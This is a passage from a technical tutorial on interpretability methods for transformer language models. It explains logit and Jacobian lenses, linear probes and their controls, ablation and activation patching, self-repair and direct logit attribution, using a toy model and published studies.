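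Other details of the fit mattered more. Excluding the first 32 positions of each sequence, where vectors can be unusually large, improved the average early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408. That was still far behind the logit lens, but a twentyfold change from one setting suggests that the fit may not have been the best available. The test also used its own lenses instead of the published GPT-2 lens that Zahedi and colleagues mention. Belrose and colleagues had already noted that GPT-2 is a favourable case for the logit lens. The models tested, with 124 and 355 million parameters, are also far smaller than those on which the Jacobian lens has done well. The result is a good reason to run the logit lens alongside the Jacobian lens on any small model, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

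### Signs of a bad reading

Frequent filler tokens at the top of the list are the easiest warning to spot. GPT-2's final normalisation includes a learned bias, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the prompt, and in the test just described this amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. With the bias removed, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer went from 43 to 910. Much of its apparent success there came from favouring common words. (The Jacobian lens got worse as well, and still lost at every layer.)

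A variant of the Jacobian lens that kept only the largest 1% of the matrix entries seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. Counting the distinct top tokens at each layer can reveal this kind of failure. Scoring each prompt with another prompt's answer, as in the multiplication plan, also helps, because a lens that merely ranks numbers highly will score well with both the correct answer and the swapped one.

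When a lens returns formatting tokens, averaging may have hidden a word. At the position of the word "comfortable" in Gemma, the Jacobian lens returned formatting tokens up to layer 12 and first ranked "comfortable" among the top five tokens at layer 23. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse in the early layers. They attribute this to the average derivative, which keeps only a word's consistent effects, whereas a word with many senses has different effects in different contexts. Copying in the vector from a prompt with another word still changed the answer in at least 80% of cases, so the vector did carry information about the word.

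All three lenses have trouble with answers that span several tokens. If a tokenizer splits 391 into digits, a reading just before the answer covers only the first digit. Researchers can put the correct earlier digits into the prompt and read each remaining digit at its own position. That doesn't help with an intermediate value, which may never appear in the text. The model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but a lens limited to single tokens can't label it. Phrases can be easier to recognise, though Gurnee and colleagues still had to infer that the separate entries "prompt" and "injection" belonged together.

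The choice of layer can also determine whether a lens finds anything. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave oddly so they can test detection methods on them. These models treated false facts about baking as true, favoured Italian food or brought up submarines in military contexts. The researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between each model's activations and those of the model it came from, then summed the probabilities of tokens related to the behaviour. For the 16-layer OLMo2-1B, they did this at layers 7, 14 and 15, counting from 0.

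One submarine model scored 0.0004 at layer 7, 0.003 at layer 14 and 0.69 at layer 15. An Italian-food model's score fell from 0.024 at layer 7 to 0.003 at layer 14 and 0.0001 at layer 15. Reading only the middle layer would have missed the submarine behaviour, and reading only the last would have missed the Italian-food one. The low scores need some caution, since Szablewski and colleagues write that nearly all layer-7 results were at or below the noise level, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.024 in their own table. Their main comparison uses the best of the three layers for each model. It can't establish which lens is better, because the Jacobian lens and the logit lens are the same by construction at the last layer.

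## Testing what information a layer holds with linear probes

The logit lens missed the sign that layer 1 of the toy model wrote to x2. A linear probe can find it, because it learns its own direction from labelled examples. It can therefore look for any property that a researcher can label, including ones that the model would never put into a single word. The procedure is short:

1. Run the model on labelled prompts and save the residual vector after every layer, at one position with a fixed role.
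2. Set aside some templates and some underlying questions for testing.
3. Fit a separate probe at each layer: logistic regression for a category, ridge regression for a number.
4. Plot the score on the held-out prompts against the layer, next to the score for guessing.

For a yes-or-no property, the probe at layer l computes

p(yes) = sigmoid(w(l) · h(l+1) + b(l))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Training chooses w(l) and b(l) to fit the labels, with a penalty on large weights (regularisation). The penalty matters because a residual vector may have 4,096 entries while the experiment has only 500 prompts. With more entries than prompts, an unpenalised probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones.

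Splitting the data into training and test sets needs as much care as fitting the probe. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) probed for how likely people thought an object was to appear in a scene, such as a tractor on a farm. Bogdan kept all pairs with the same object in the same set, so the probe couldn't score well by learning that some objects get high ratings in every scene. For another property, whether an animal would eat a given food, Bogdan trained the probe on herbivores and tested it on carnivores, which reverses the right answer for each food.

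In the four-layer example, the results look like this:

| Probe target | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, from the stream | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| t, from the stream | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| s, from the layer's own output | | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| s + t, from the stream (share of variance explained) | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

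The probe detects s two layers earlier than the logit lens does. It detects t just as easily, though nothing in the model uses t. The third row shows that layer 2 adds no information about s, which can't be seen from the flat line in the first row.

### Rises, plateaus and falls

A probe curve shows how easily a linear classifier can extract a property at one position after each layer. No layer can add information about the prompt, since the tokens already determine every later vector, so a rise means that a layer made the property easier to extract there. Its attention sublayer may have brought the information from another token, its MLP may have computed the property, or the layer may have cancelled an interfering signal. Probing the attention and MLP outputs separately narrows down the possible explanations.

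The residual stream produces a plateau in probe accuracy by default. The layers along the plateau may use the property constantly, rewrite it in a new form or not use it at all, and a new probe trained at each layer would score the same in all three cases.

A fall in probe accuracy is hard to interpret. The model may have erased the property, recoded it in a form that no linear probe can detect, or added larger signals that make it harder for a probe to learn from a few hundred prompts. The information may also still be available at another token position.

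### When the probe does the computing

In the last row of the table, a probe recovers the sum of s and t perfectly after layer 2, even though no layer adds them, because a sum is a linear function of its parts. The same thing can happen with 23 + 17. If attention has copied both numbers to the last position, and each can be read along its own direction, a linear regression can do the addition itself. The addition probes on Llama 3, discussed under arithmetic, may have this problem.

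Multiplication is a safer task to probe, but a linear function of the two operands still explains about 90% of the variance in their product across all 8,100 two-digit problems. A regression probe that explains 90% of the variance is therefore no evidence that the model multiplied anything. A sensible baseline is the same regression trained directly on the two operands or their embeddings, and only the probe's improvement over that baseline is informative.

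More flexible probes make the problem worse. In the toy model, no linear probe can classify the product s × t correctly for all four sign combinations, but a small neural network could do so by multiplying the two coordinates itself.

### Control tasks, code lengths and random weights

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning. For a task such as part-of-speech tagging, they give each word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. Language offers no rule that links these labels to the words, so a probe can predict them only by memorising. Then

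selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is weak evidence of what the layer holds. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change a layer map. In ELMo, a language model that predates transformer-based ones, probes on the first layer had slightly better part-of-speech accuracy than probes on the second, but those on the second were much more selective. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better.

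Selectivity works best for regular properties. A probe for a word's dictionary form has to distinguish thousands of items, many of them rare, and it can hardly do that without memorising. Low selectivity in that case is due to the task as much as to the layer.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In the version that is easiest to compute, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and retrains the probe after each one:

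length = n(1) × log2(K) − Σ log2 p(labels of the next block)

The code treats all K values as equally likely for each of the first n(1) labels. Each later block takes few bits to encode if a probe trained on the earlier blocks predicts it well. Suppose probes on two layers both reach 95% accuracy on 1,000 yes-or-no labels, one after 50 examples and the other after 800. If each probe guesses until then and is well calibrated afterwards, encoding the labels takes about 320 bits with the first layer and 860 with the second. The layers would look the same if compared only by probe accuracy after training on a large set.

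Probing a copy of the model with random weights tests how much information the architecture and the tokens supply without any training. Random layers still preserve much of a word's identity, which is often enough to determine its part of speech. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that probes on untrained recurrent networks did strikingly well on syntactic tasks, though the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. So probes on the random copy and the trained model need the same number of training examples, and it's worth repeating the comparison with fewer.

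### Removing the property

None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting the property and checking how the model's predictions changed. They trained a linear probe, projected the vectors onto the space where that probe's output no longer varies, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then ran the rest of the model on the edited vectors.

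In the toy model, deleting t after layer 2 leaves the score at 4, while deleting s there reduces it to 0. In real models the comparison needs a baseline, because projecting out dozens of directions harms the model regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. Working mainly with BERT, they found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property hurt the model's word predictions.

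Deleting grammatical number may also delete other features that tend to occur with it in the training data, so a drop in performance isn't always due to the loss of number itself. If performance doesn't drop, later layers may have used a remaining non-linear trace of number or retrieved the information again from an unedited token.

### The BERT pipeline

The best-known layer ordering came from probing BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once and learns by predicting hidden words. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether BERT's layers follow the order in which older language software analysed a sentence. They used edge probing, in which a classifier receives the vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between the two.

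Tenney and colleagues summarised each task in two ways. One was to let the classifier learn a weighted mixture of all layers and take the weighted average layer number. The other was cumulative: they trained a classifier on the embeddings alone, another on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on, and recorded the gain Δ(l) from adding each layer. The expected layer is then

expected layer = Σ l × Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

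If accuracy is 60% from the embeddings, 80% with layer 1 added and 90% with layer 2 added, and later layers add nothing, the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 30, or about 1.3.

On average, the tasks followed the traditional order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference, which links a pronoun to what it refers to. For individual sentences, BERT's early, low-level reading often changed once the meaning became clear in later layers.

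An expected layer reflects both how hard a property is to predict and where the model represents it. If the word alone is usually enough to predict the answer, as with parts of speech, the gains come early and later layers can add little, whatever they do. More broadly, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain BERT. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, they used a probe that also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and found regularities stronger than those tied to depth. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, adds that edge probing does not explain why a layer should specialise in one property rather than another.

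Later evidence supports the ordering in a weaker form. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly confirms it with a geometric method that averages the vectors of sentences with the same structure to isolate their syntax. But *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites work on GPT-2 that found grammatical features spread over all the layers and shifting with sentence complexity. In newer models, too, endings such as the past tense stay readable at nearly every layer, while the identity of the word itself becomes harder to read with depth.

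### The hierarchy in Llama models

Bogdan extended probing from grammar to increasingly complex relations. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, properties of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were most readable in layers 2–7. Relations between two items, such as a church and an organ, were most readable in layers 8–12, and analogies between four items in layers 10–15.

The hardest analogy test is the most informative. A valid text linked a seed and a tree to an egg and a chicken, and the invalid version swapped only the last two words. Both halves still contained a related pair, so the probe had to detect the mismatch between them. The peak for analogies came only slightly later than the peak for pairs and is based on fifty analogies and their rearrangements, so I would not rely on the exact gap. The difference between single objects and pairs is clearer.

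Adding about 100 words of filler after the text and probing at the last filler word moved the peaks to deeper layers. Bogdan connects this shift with later layers handling document-wide information, but notes that the probe was still recovering a narrow fact from the first sentence. Part of the shift may happen simply because attention first has to carry that fact to the new position.

In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the curves for pairs and analogies peaked in layers 12–16, dropped, and peaked again in layers 25–33. None of the experiments on the small model gave two peaks. Bogdan suggests that large models may move up and down in abstraction, or run several hierarchies side by side. With only one model of each size, it's hard to tell whether the two peaks are an effect of scale or a peculiarity of Llama-3.3-70B.

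Even when a probe clearly detects an analogy, the model may not be able to answer questions about it. For complex analogies, *When Models Know More Than They Say* found that prompting did not always elicit information that probes could decode.

### Testing a probe on other layers

Training a separate probe at each layer hides changes in how the model encodes information. Suppose an extra layer at the end of the toy model subtracted 4s from x2, turning 2s into −2s. A new probe would still recover s perfectly, but the probe trained after layer 1 would be wrong every time. Training a probe at one layer and testing it at another can expose such a reversal.

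Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, applied this idea to Greek, where case endings mark who did what and the verb can come before or after its subject. They built 128 sentences whose relative clauses put either the subject first (the standard order) or the verb first, and ran them through a Greek version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 also worked on many of the other layers in that range, which suggests that these middle layers share a code. They then trained one probe on layers 20–31 and tested it on each of layers 0–19.

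The late probe had a below-chance AUC on a run of early layers. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence of one class above a random sentence of the other, so a value below 0.5 means the ranking tends to be backwards. The signs of the probe weights also flipped around layer 22. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode word order toward the standard form rather than simply losing it.

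Their most striking result, that the late probe labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as standard, is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the standard sentences that way. A general shift in the activations between early and late layers could make the probe give almost every sentence the same label. The reversed ranking is better evidence because the AUC doesn't depend on the probe's decision threshold.

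Another difficulty is that the probe received only four numbers per sentence and layer (the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the activations), not the residual vectors. A reversal in these statistics need not correspond to a reversed direction in the residual stream. Decoding also fell towards chance in the final layers, so the probe weights there are based on a weak signal. The pattern did recur with 1,024 sentences and in two related models. Zacharopoulos and colleagues accept that only an intervention could settle the question, and that their design can't separate a preference for standard syntax from a preference for the more frequent order.

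### Curves with several peaks

Researchers often take the layer where a probe scores highest and treat it as the layer for that property. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that this single best layer misleads, because many curves have more than one peak. Henry doesn't train a probe at each layer, but computes a separation score between texts of two classes, A and B:

S(l) = distance between the class means / √(average of the two within-class variances)

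Henry sums each variance over all coordinates. The tests covered 35 models and seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, with 250 pairs of texts per concept. Henry splits each curve of separation across layers at its low points and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. For example, in the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, separation by temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12, counting from 0.

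Across 34 cases with two peaks, the directions that separated the classes at the shallow and deep peaks had an average cosine similarity between 0.12 and 0.41, depending on the concept. A direction taken from one peak is therefore a poor substitute for the other. Henry's data don't show whether the model has two distinct features or one that rotates gradually.

However, the number of peaks depends on the settings. In one analysis of GPT-2 XL, a peak had to stand out by at least 10% of the curve's maximum, and the seven concepts gave seven zones, one each. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% gave ten zones. The score can also change for irrelevant reasons. In the toy model, the separation by s is infinite after layer 1 because the two classes have no internal spread. It drops to 4 after layer 2 only because that layer writes t, even though a probe for s scores 100% after both layers.

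The August 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier one and confirms none of its seven advance predictions. One prediction was that concepts would form in a similar order across models. The typical rank correlation with the average order was 0.05 when Henry used the zone with the highest overall score, but 0.43 with the tallest peak. A follow-up on four models replaced the texts, which a single language model had written, with pairs written by several models. This moved the peaks by a median of 9.4% of the network's depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model.

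Henry also tested whether a layer just past the end of a zone is better to probe than the peak. The later layer gave a more precise probe in 69% of 493 comparisons, but against a control layer at matched depth the figure was 53%, so most of the advantage came from probing deeper. In a small behavioural test, removing a concept's direction at its peak affected next-token predictions no more reliably than removing it at matched control layers.

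## Removing or replacing a layer's output

To test whether the answer depends on a layer, researchers run the model again with something else in place of the layer's output:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the score.
2. Run it again up to the chosen layer, and add a replacement r to the stream instead of the layer's own output.
3. Let every later layer compute its output from the altered stream.
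4. Record the drop (the first score minus the second) and average it over prompts.

For a whole layer, the update equation becomes

h(l+1) = h(l) + r

If the replacement r is 0, the model skips the layer. Researchers can also replace only the attention output or only the MLP output. If they zero the attention output, the MLP in the same layer still runs, but its input lacks what attention would have added.

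The effect of a replacement also depends on where it applies. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, skip a layer either throughout the run or only while the model processes the prompt. If skipping it only during the prompt damages the answer, the damage must come from losing information that the layer would have left at the prompt's tokens. They also subtract a layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, which tests whether that later layer uses it.

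Zeroing each layer of the four-layer example in turn gives these results:

| Layer removed | Layer 3 writes | Layer 4 writes | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | | 3 | 1 |

The score depends on the sign from layer 1 but not on the template marker from layer 2. Layer 3 adds 3 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 2, because layer 4 then adds 2 instead of 1.

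### What to put in the layer's place

Zero is the easiest replacement, but it is arbitrary. Part of a layer's output may be the same on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it. Suppose layer 2 of the toy model always wrote 5 to x3, and layer 3 multiplied its own output by x3/5. Zeroing layer 2 would switch off layer 3 and lower the score by 2, even though layer 2 carries no information about the prompt. Replacing layer 2's output with its mean would not change the score.

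| Replacement | What it leaves in place | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing the layer wrote | Later layers lose a constant they rely on, and the length of the stream changes |
| Mean over the task's prompts | The constant part, including facts true of the whole task (for example, that the answer is a number) | The mean may be unlike the output on any real prompt |
| Output from a random prompt (resample ablation) | The constant part, at a realistic size | It brings in information about the other prompt, and results vary with the choice of prompt |
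| Output from a matched prompt | Everything the two prompts share | Steps common to both prompts look unimportant |
| The constant that hurts least (optimal ablation) | Whatever fixed value suits the later layers best | It needs a separate optimisation for each component |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from replacing a layer's output, and only the first measures what the layer contributed. The first, deletion, removes information that later layers would have used. The second, spoofing, gives later layers false information, so that they process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

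The toy model shows how much spoofing can raise the loss. With layer 1 zeroed, the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and its log loss (minus the logarithm of the right answer's probability) rises by about 0.68. If layer 1's output is instead taken from a random prompt, the sign is wrong half the time, and the model is then 98% sure of the wrong answer. The average loss rises by 2.0, about three times as much, although both replacements remove the same information. The average logit difference is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't show the extra loss from spoofing.

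Optimal ablation keeps spoofing to a minimum. Li and Janson replace the component's output with

a* = the constant a that minimises the ablated model's average loss on the task

where the loss measures how far its predictions are from the intact model's. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average. Drawing the replacement at random only averages the losses of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Mueller and colleagues find the constant by starting from the mean and running up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent, and they stop early if the loss on separate prompts stops improving.

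The best constant can differ from the mean. If s were +1 on 75% of the toy prompts, the mean of layer 1's output would be 1, and replacing the output with that mean would make the model give "+1" a probability of 88% on every prompt. The best constant, about 0.53, gives "+1" a probability of 74%, which is the average probability the intact model gives it across the prompts.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating one attention head or MLP at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation raised the loss 11% as much as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods was therefore spoofing. The rankings of components differed less. Their rank correlation with the ranking from matched prompts was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation,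 and 0.59 for zero ablation. This evidence comes from one task in a small model, but it suggests that mean ablation is good enough to find the layers that matter most, though the sizes of the measured increases in loss need more caution.

### Pushing the model outside its normal range

Any replacement can produce a combination of activations that no real prompt would produce, and training does not prepare a model to handle such combinations. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, are especially concerned about zero ablation because it changes the norm of the residual stream the most. They suggest avoiding it or holding the normalisation at its original value. Random noise has a similar problem. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high when they corrupted the prompt with noise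 as when they swapped in another subject.

One way to check for this is to disturb the model equally strongly at random. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this in a vision model. Its random disturbances have the same length and position as the change caused by removing a block, and one version also keeps the size of every entry and randomises only the signs. If such a disturbance hurts performance as much as removing the block does, the drop in performance is no evidence that the block's content mattered. The same control would work for language models and needs no new prompts.

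### Patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces a layer's output on one prompt with its output on the other prompt in a contrast pair. Researchers call the run on the original prompt the clean run and the run on the altered prompt the corrupted run. They can copy an activation in either direction, and the score is always the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer.

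Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run, also known as denoising, tests how much of the original behaviour it restores, and the recovery formula given earlier measures this. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, or noising, tests how much it breaks:

broken = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run scores 4 and the corrupted run scores −4, then a corrupted activation that lowers the score to 0 when inserted into the clean run has caused a drop equal to half of the difference between the two runs.

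An activation that restores the answer by itself is sufficient, given everything the two prompts share. An activation that breaks the answer when corrupted is necessary. Neither property implies the other, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two components, A and B. Suppose each equals 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the answer is right when the output is 1:

| Output | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
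|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so A restores nothing | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the answer breaks |
| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so A restores the answer | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing breaks |

Swapping A and B gives the same results. Denoising therefore misses both inputs of an AND, and noising misses both inputs of an OR. A step that needs two facts, such as the two operands of a multiplication, behaves like an AND if both facts differ between the prompts. A component with a backup behaves like an OR. Researchers rarely know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to patch in both directions.

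Denoising can also give a late layer credit for work done by earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognises the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean value restores the answer, because that value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting either component in an otherwise clean run breaks the answer. A map based only on denoising would therefore show the neuron but not the head.

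### Patching the whole stream or one layer's output

Both directions also work on the whole residual stream after a layer. Because this locates the information rather than the layer that produced it, the results can look very different from those for single layers. Suppose the toy model runs on a prompt with s = +1, and the patches come from a prompt with s = −1:

| Layer | Score with its output patched | Broken | Score with the whole stream after it patched | Broken |
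|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | −4 | 1 |

Patching the residual stream after layer 1 or any later layer flips the answer. This includes layer 2, which adds nothing relevant, because the stream there still contains the sign that layer 1 wrote. Patching before layer 1 would change nothing, since the sign has not yet reached this position. The jump in the patching effect from 0 to 1 shows where the information arrives, but the flat stretch afterwards doesn't mean that the later layers contribute equally. The effect is always 1 after the last layer, because the final stream at the answer position fully determines the prediction.

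In a real prompt, the curve at the token that carries a fact would typically do the opposite. Patching there has a large effect in early layers and a smaller one after attention has copied the fact elsewhere. Comparing the two positions shows roughly when the information moves, and patching the sublayer outputs helps identify which layers move or transform it.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tried both kinds of intervention on school mathematics problems that a model solved correctly until they changed a name or rewrote "$5" as "5 dollars". In 60 such failures from Qwen2.5-7B, copying the residual stream from the original problem into the changed tokens, one layer at a time, never restored the right answer, but zeroing a single layer's MLP restored it in 29. In Llama-3-8B, copying the stream restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures and zeroing an MLP restored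 it in 46.

The evidence doesn't fully support Han and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen's failures are spread over many layers, with the MLPs mainly responsible. Patching all the changed tokens early in the network should come close to rerunning the original problem, so a recovery rate of zero is odd. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" can change the number of tokens, which may have misaligned the patches. In the zeroing test, a problem counts as recovered if removing the MLP from any one of the model's 28 layers gives the right answer, so an unstable answer could become correct again by chance in one of those attempts. Testing random disturbances of matched size would show how often that happens.

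### The discovery of self-repair

In the toy model, layer 4 makes up for part of what layer 3 would have added. Researchers first saw something similar in 2022 in GPT-2 small. When they removed the name mover heads, other heads that normally did little began to copy the name. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backups.

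McGrath and colleagues found the effect a year later in a model trained without dropout, which ruled out dropout as the general explanation. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, one at a time, and measured what every later layer then added directly to the logit of the model's top answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, which they called the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit, and these lowered it less after the replacement.

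Across 1,209 factual prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the logit lost by removing a middle layer. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. The repair was incomplete on average, so removing these layers still lowered the score.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers on factual prompts to single heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as

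self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For layer 3 of the toy model, it is −2 − (−3) = 1. In several models, the effect of removing a head was partly repaired for many heads in the later layers, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

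### Normalisation and standing opposition

Part of the repair needs no response from any later layer. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda express the change in the logit, in the case where no later layer responds, as

change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

where S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. Take a logit of 15 and a head that adds 0.5. If removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although the stream shrank by only about 2%.

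On the tokens where a head mattered most, this effect made up for about 30% of the head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the choice of replacement. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation.

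Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the self-repair to a small number of neurons that oppose the head's contribution, but oppose it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for a tenth or more of one head's direct effect. However, the neurons differed between prompts, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components oppose an earlier component all the time, rather than detecting damage to it and stepping in, so removing the earlier component also removes the opposition. To test this, they identified one or two neurons in each of four models that together carried about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then changed the neurons' values in steps, from the value for the original statement (λ = 1) through the midpoint (λ =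 0) to the value for a matched statement with the opposite verdict (λ = −1), and measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict at each step.

A backup that switches on only after damage should give a curve that stays flat and then rises. Standing opposition should give a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

with γ below zero. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted two intermediate ones with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

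Layer 4 of the toy model follows the same law. If layer 3 writes 3λ, layer 4 writes 2 − λ, which is 1 in the clean run, 2 when layer 3 is missing and 3 when layer 3's output comes from the opposite prompt. Layer 4 has no mechanism for detecting that layer 3's output was removed or replaced. It always subtracts a third of x1, which is zero when layer 3 is missing.

Ahmad and colleagues' result is good evidence for this account of individual units on a true-or-false task. It doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way, since they picked units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the lines held only within the natural range of values. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law. They attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, but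 the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Replacing a neuron's value with one from a matched prompt probably changes the length of the stream much less than replacing a whole head's output with one from unrelated text.

Layers' outputs also often oppose each other in undamaged runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they altered the strength of the earlier layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Phi, and in the OLMo models it appeared only during training. The pattern concerns whole output vectors,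 which may have little to do with the answer on a given task, but it means that removing a layer usually changes what the next one adds to the stream.

Self-repair rarely hides a very important component completely, because the repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. Rushing and Nanda worry more about borderline cases, where a difference in repair can determine whether a component appears on the map. Comparing each later layer's direct contribution with and without the removed layer shows which ones compensate.

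### Why the drops do not add up

Removing each layer of the toy model on its own lowers the score by 4, 0, 2 and 1. These drops sum to 7, although the whole score is only 4, because when layers work in sequence to produce part of the score, removing any one of them loses that same part. Self-repair can't explain the excess, since it makes the drops smaller.

Ferrando and colleagues describe how to expand a simple transformer's output into a sum over paths, each passing through some layers and bypassing the others. In the toy model, the sign can reach x1 by three paths:

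| Path | Contribution to the score | Layers on the path | Amount counted in the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 → layer 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Layer 1 → layer 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 1 → layer 3 → layer 4 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Sum | 4 | | 7 |

Removing a layer removes every path through it. All three paths start at layer 1, so removing it causes a drop of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Layer 3 is on the first and last paths, so its drop is 3 − 1 = 2. Layer 4 is on the second and last paths, so its drop is 2 − 1 = 1. Adding the drops counts each path once for every layer on it.

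The sum of the effects of removing each layer alone can also be smaller than the effect of removing them together. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both reduces it to zero. Real layers are non-linear, so their output doesn't split neatly into paths, and the only way to know the effect of removing two layers together is to remove both and measure the result.

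Even then, each layer's share depends on the order in which the layers are removed. Removing layers 3 and 4 of the toy model together causes a drop of 4, one more than the sum of their separate drops. Layer 3 accounts for 2 of the 4 if it is removed first and 3 if it is removed second, and layer 4 accounts for the rest.

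## Dividing the final score among the layers

Removing the toy model's layers one at a time gives drops in score that sum to 7, although the full score is 4. Direct logit attribution instead gives each layer a share, and the shares sum to the score. It applies the logit sum given earlier to a logit difference. In that sum, σ is the divisor of the final normalisation.

Let o(l) = a(l) + m(l) be the whole output of layer l, and let d be the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, with the gains folded in. The share of layer l is then

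share(l) = (1/σ) × o(l) · d

The embedding gets a share too, and so does the learned bias in GPT-2's final normalisation, which belongs to no layer.

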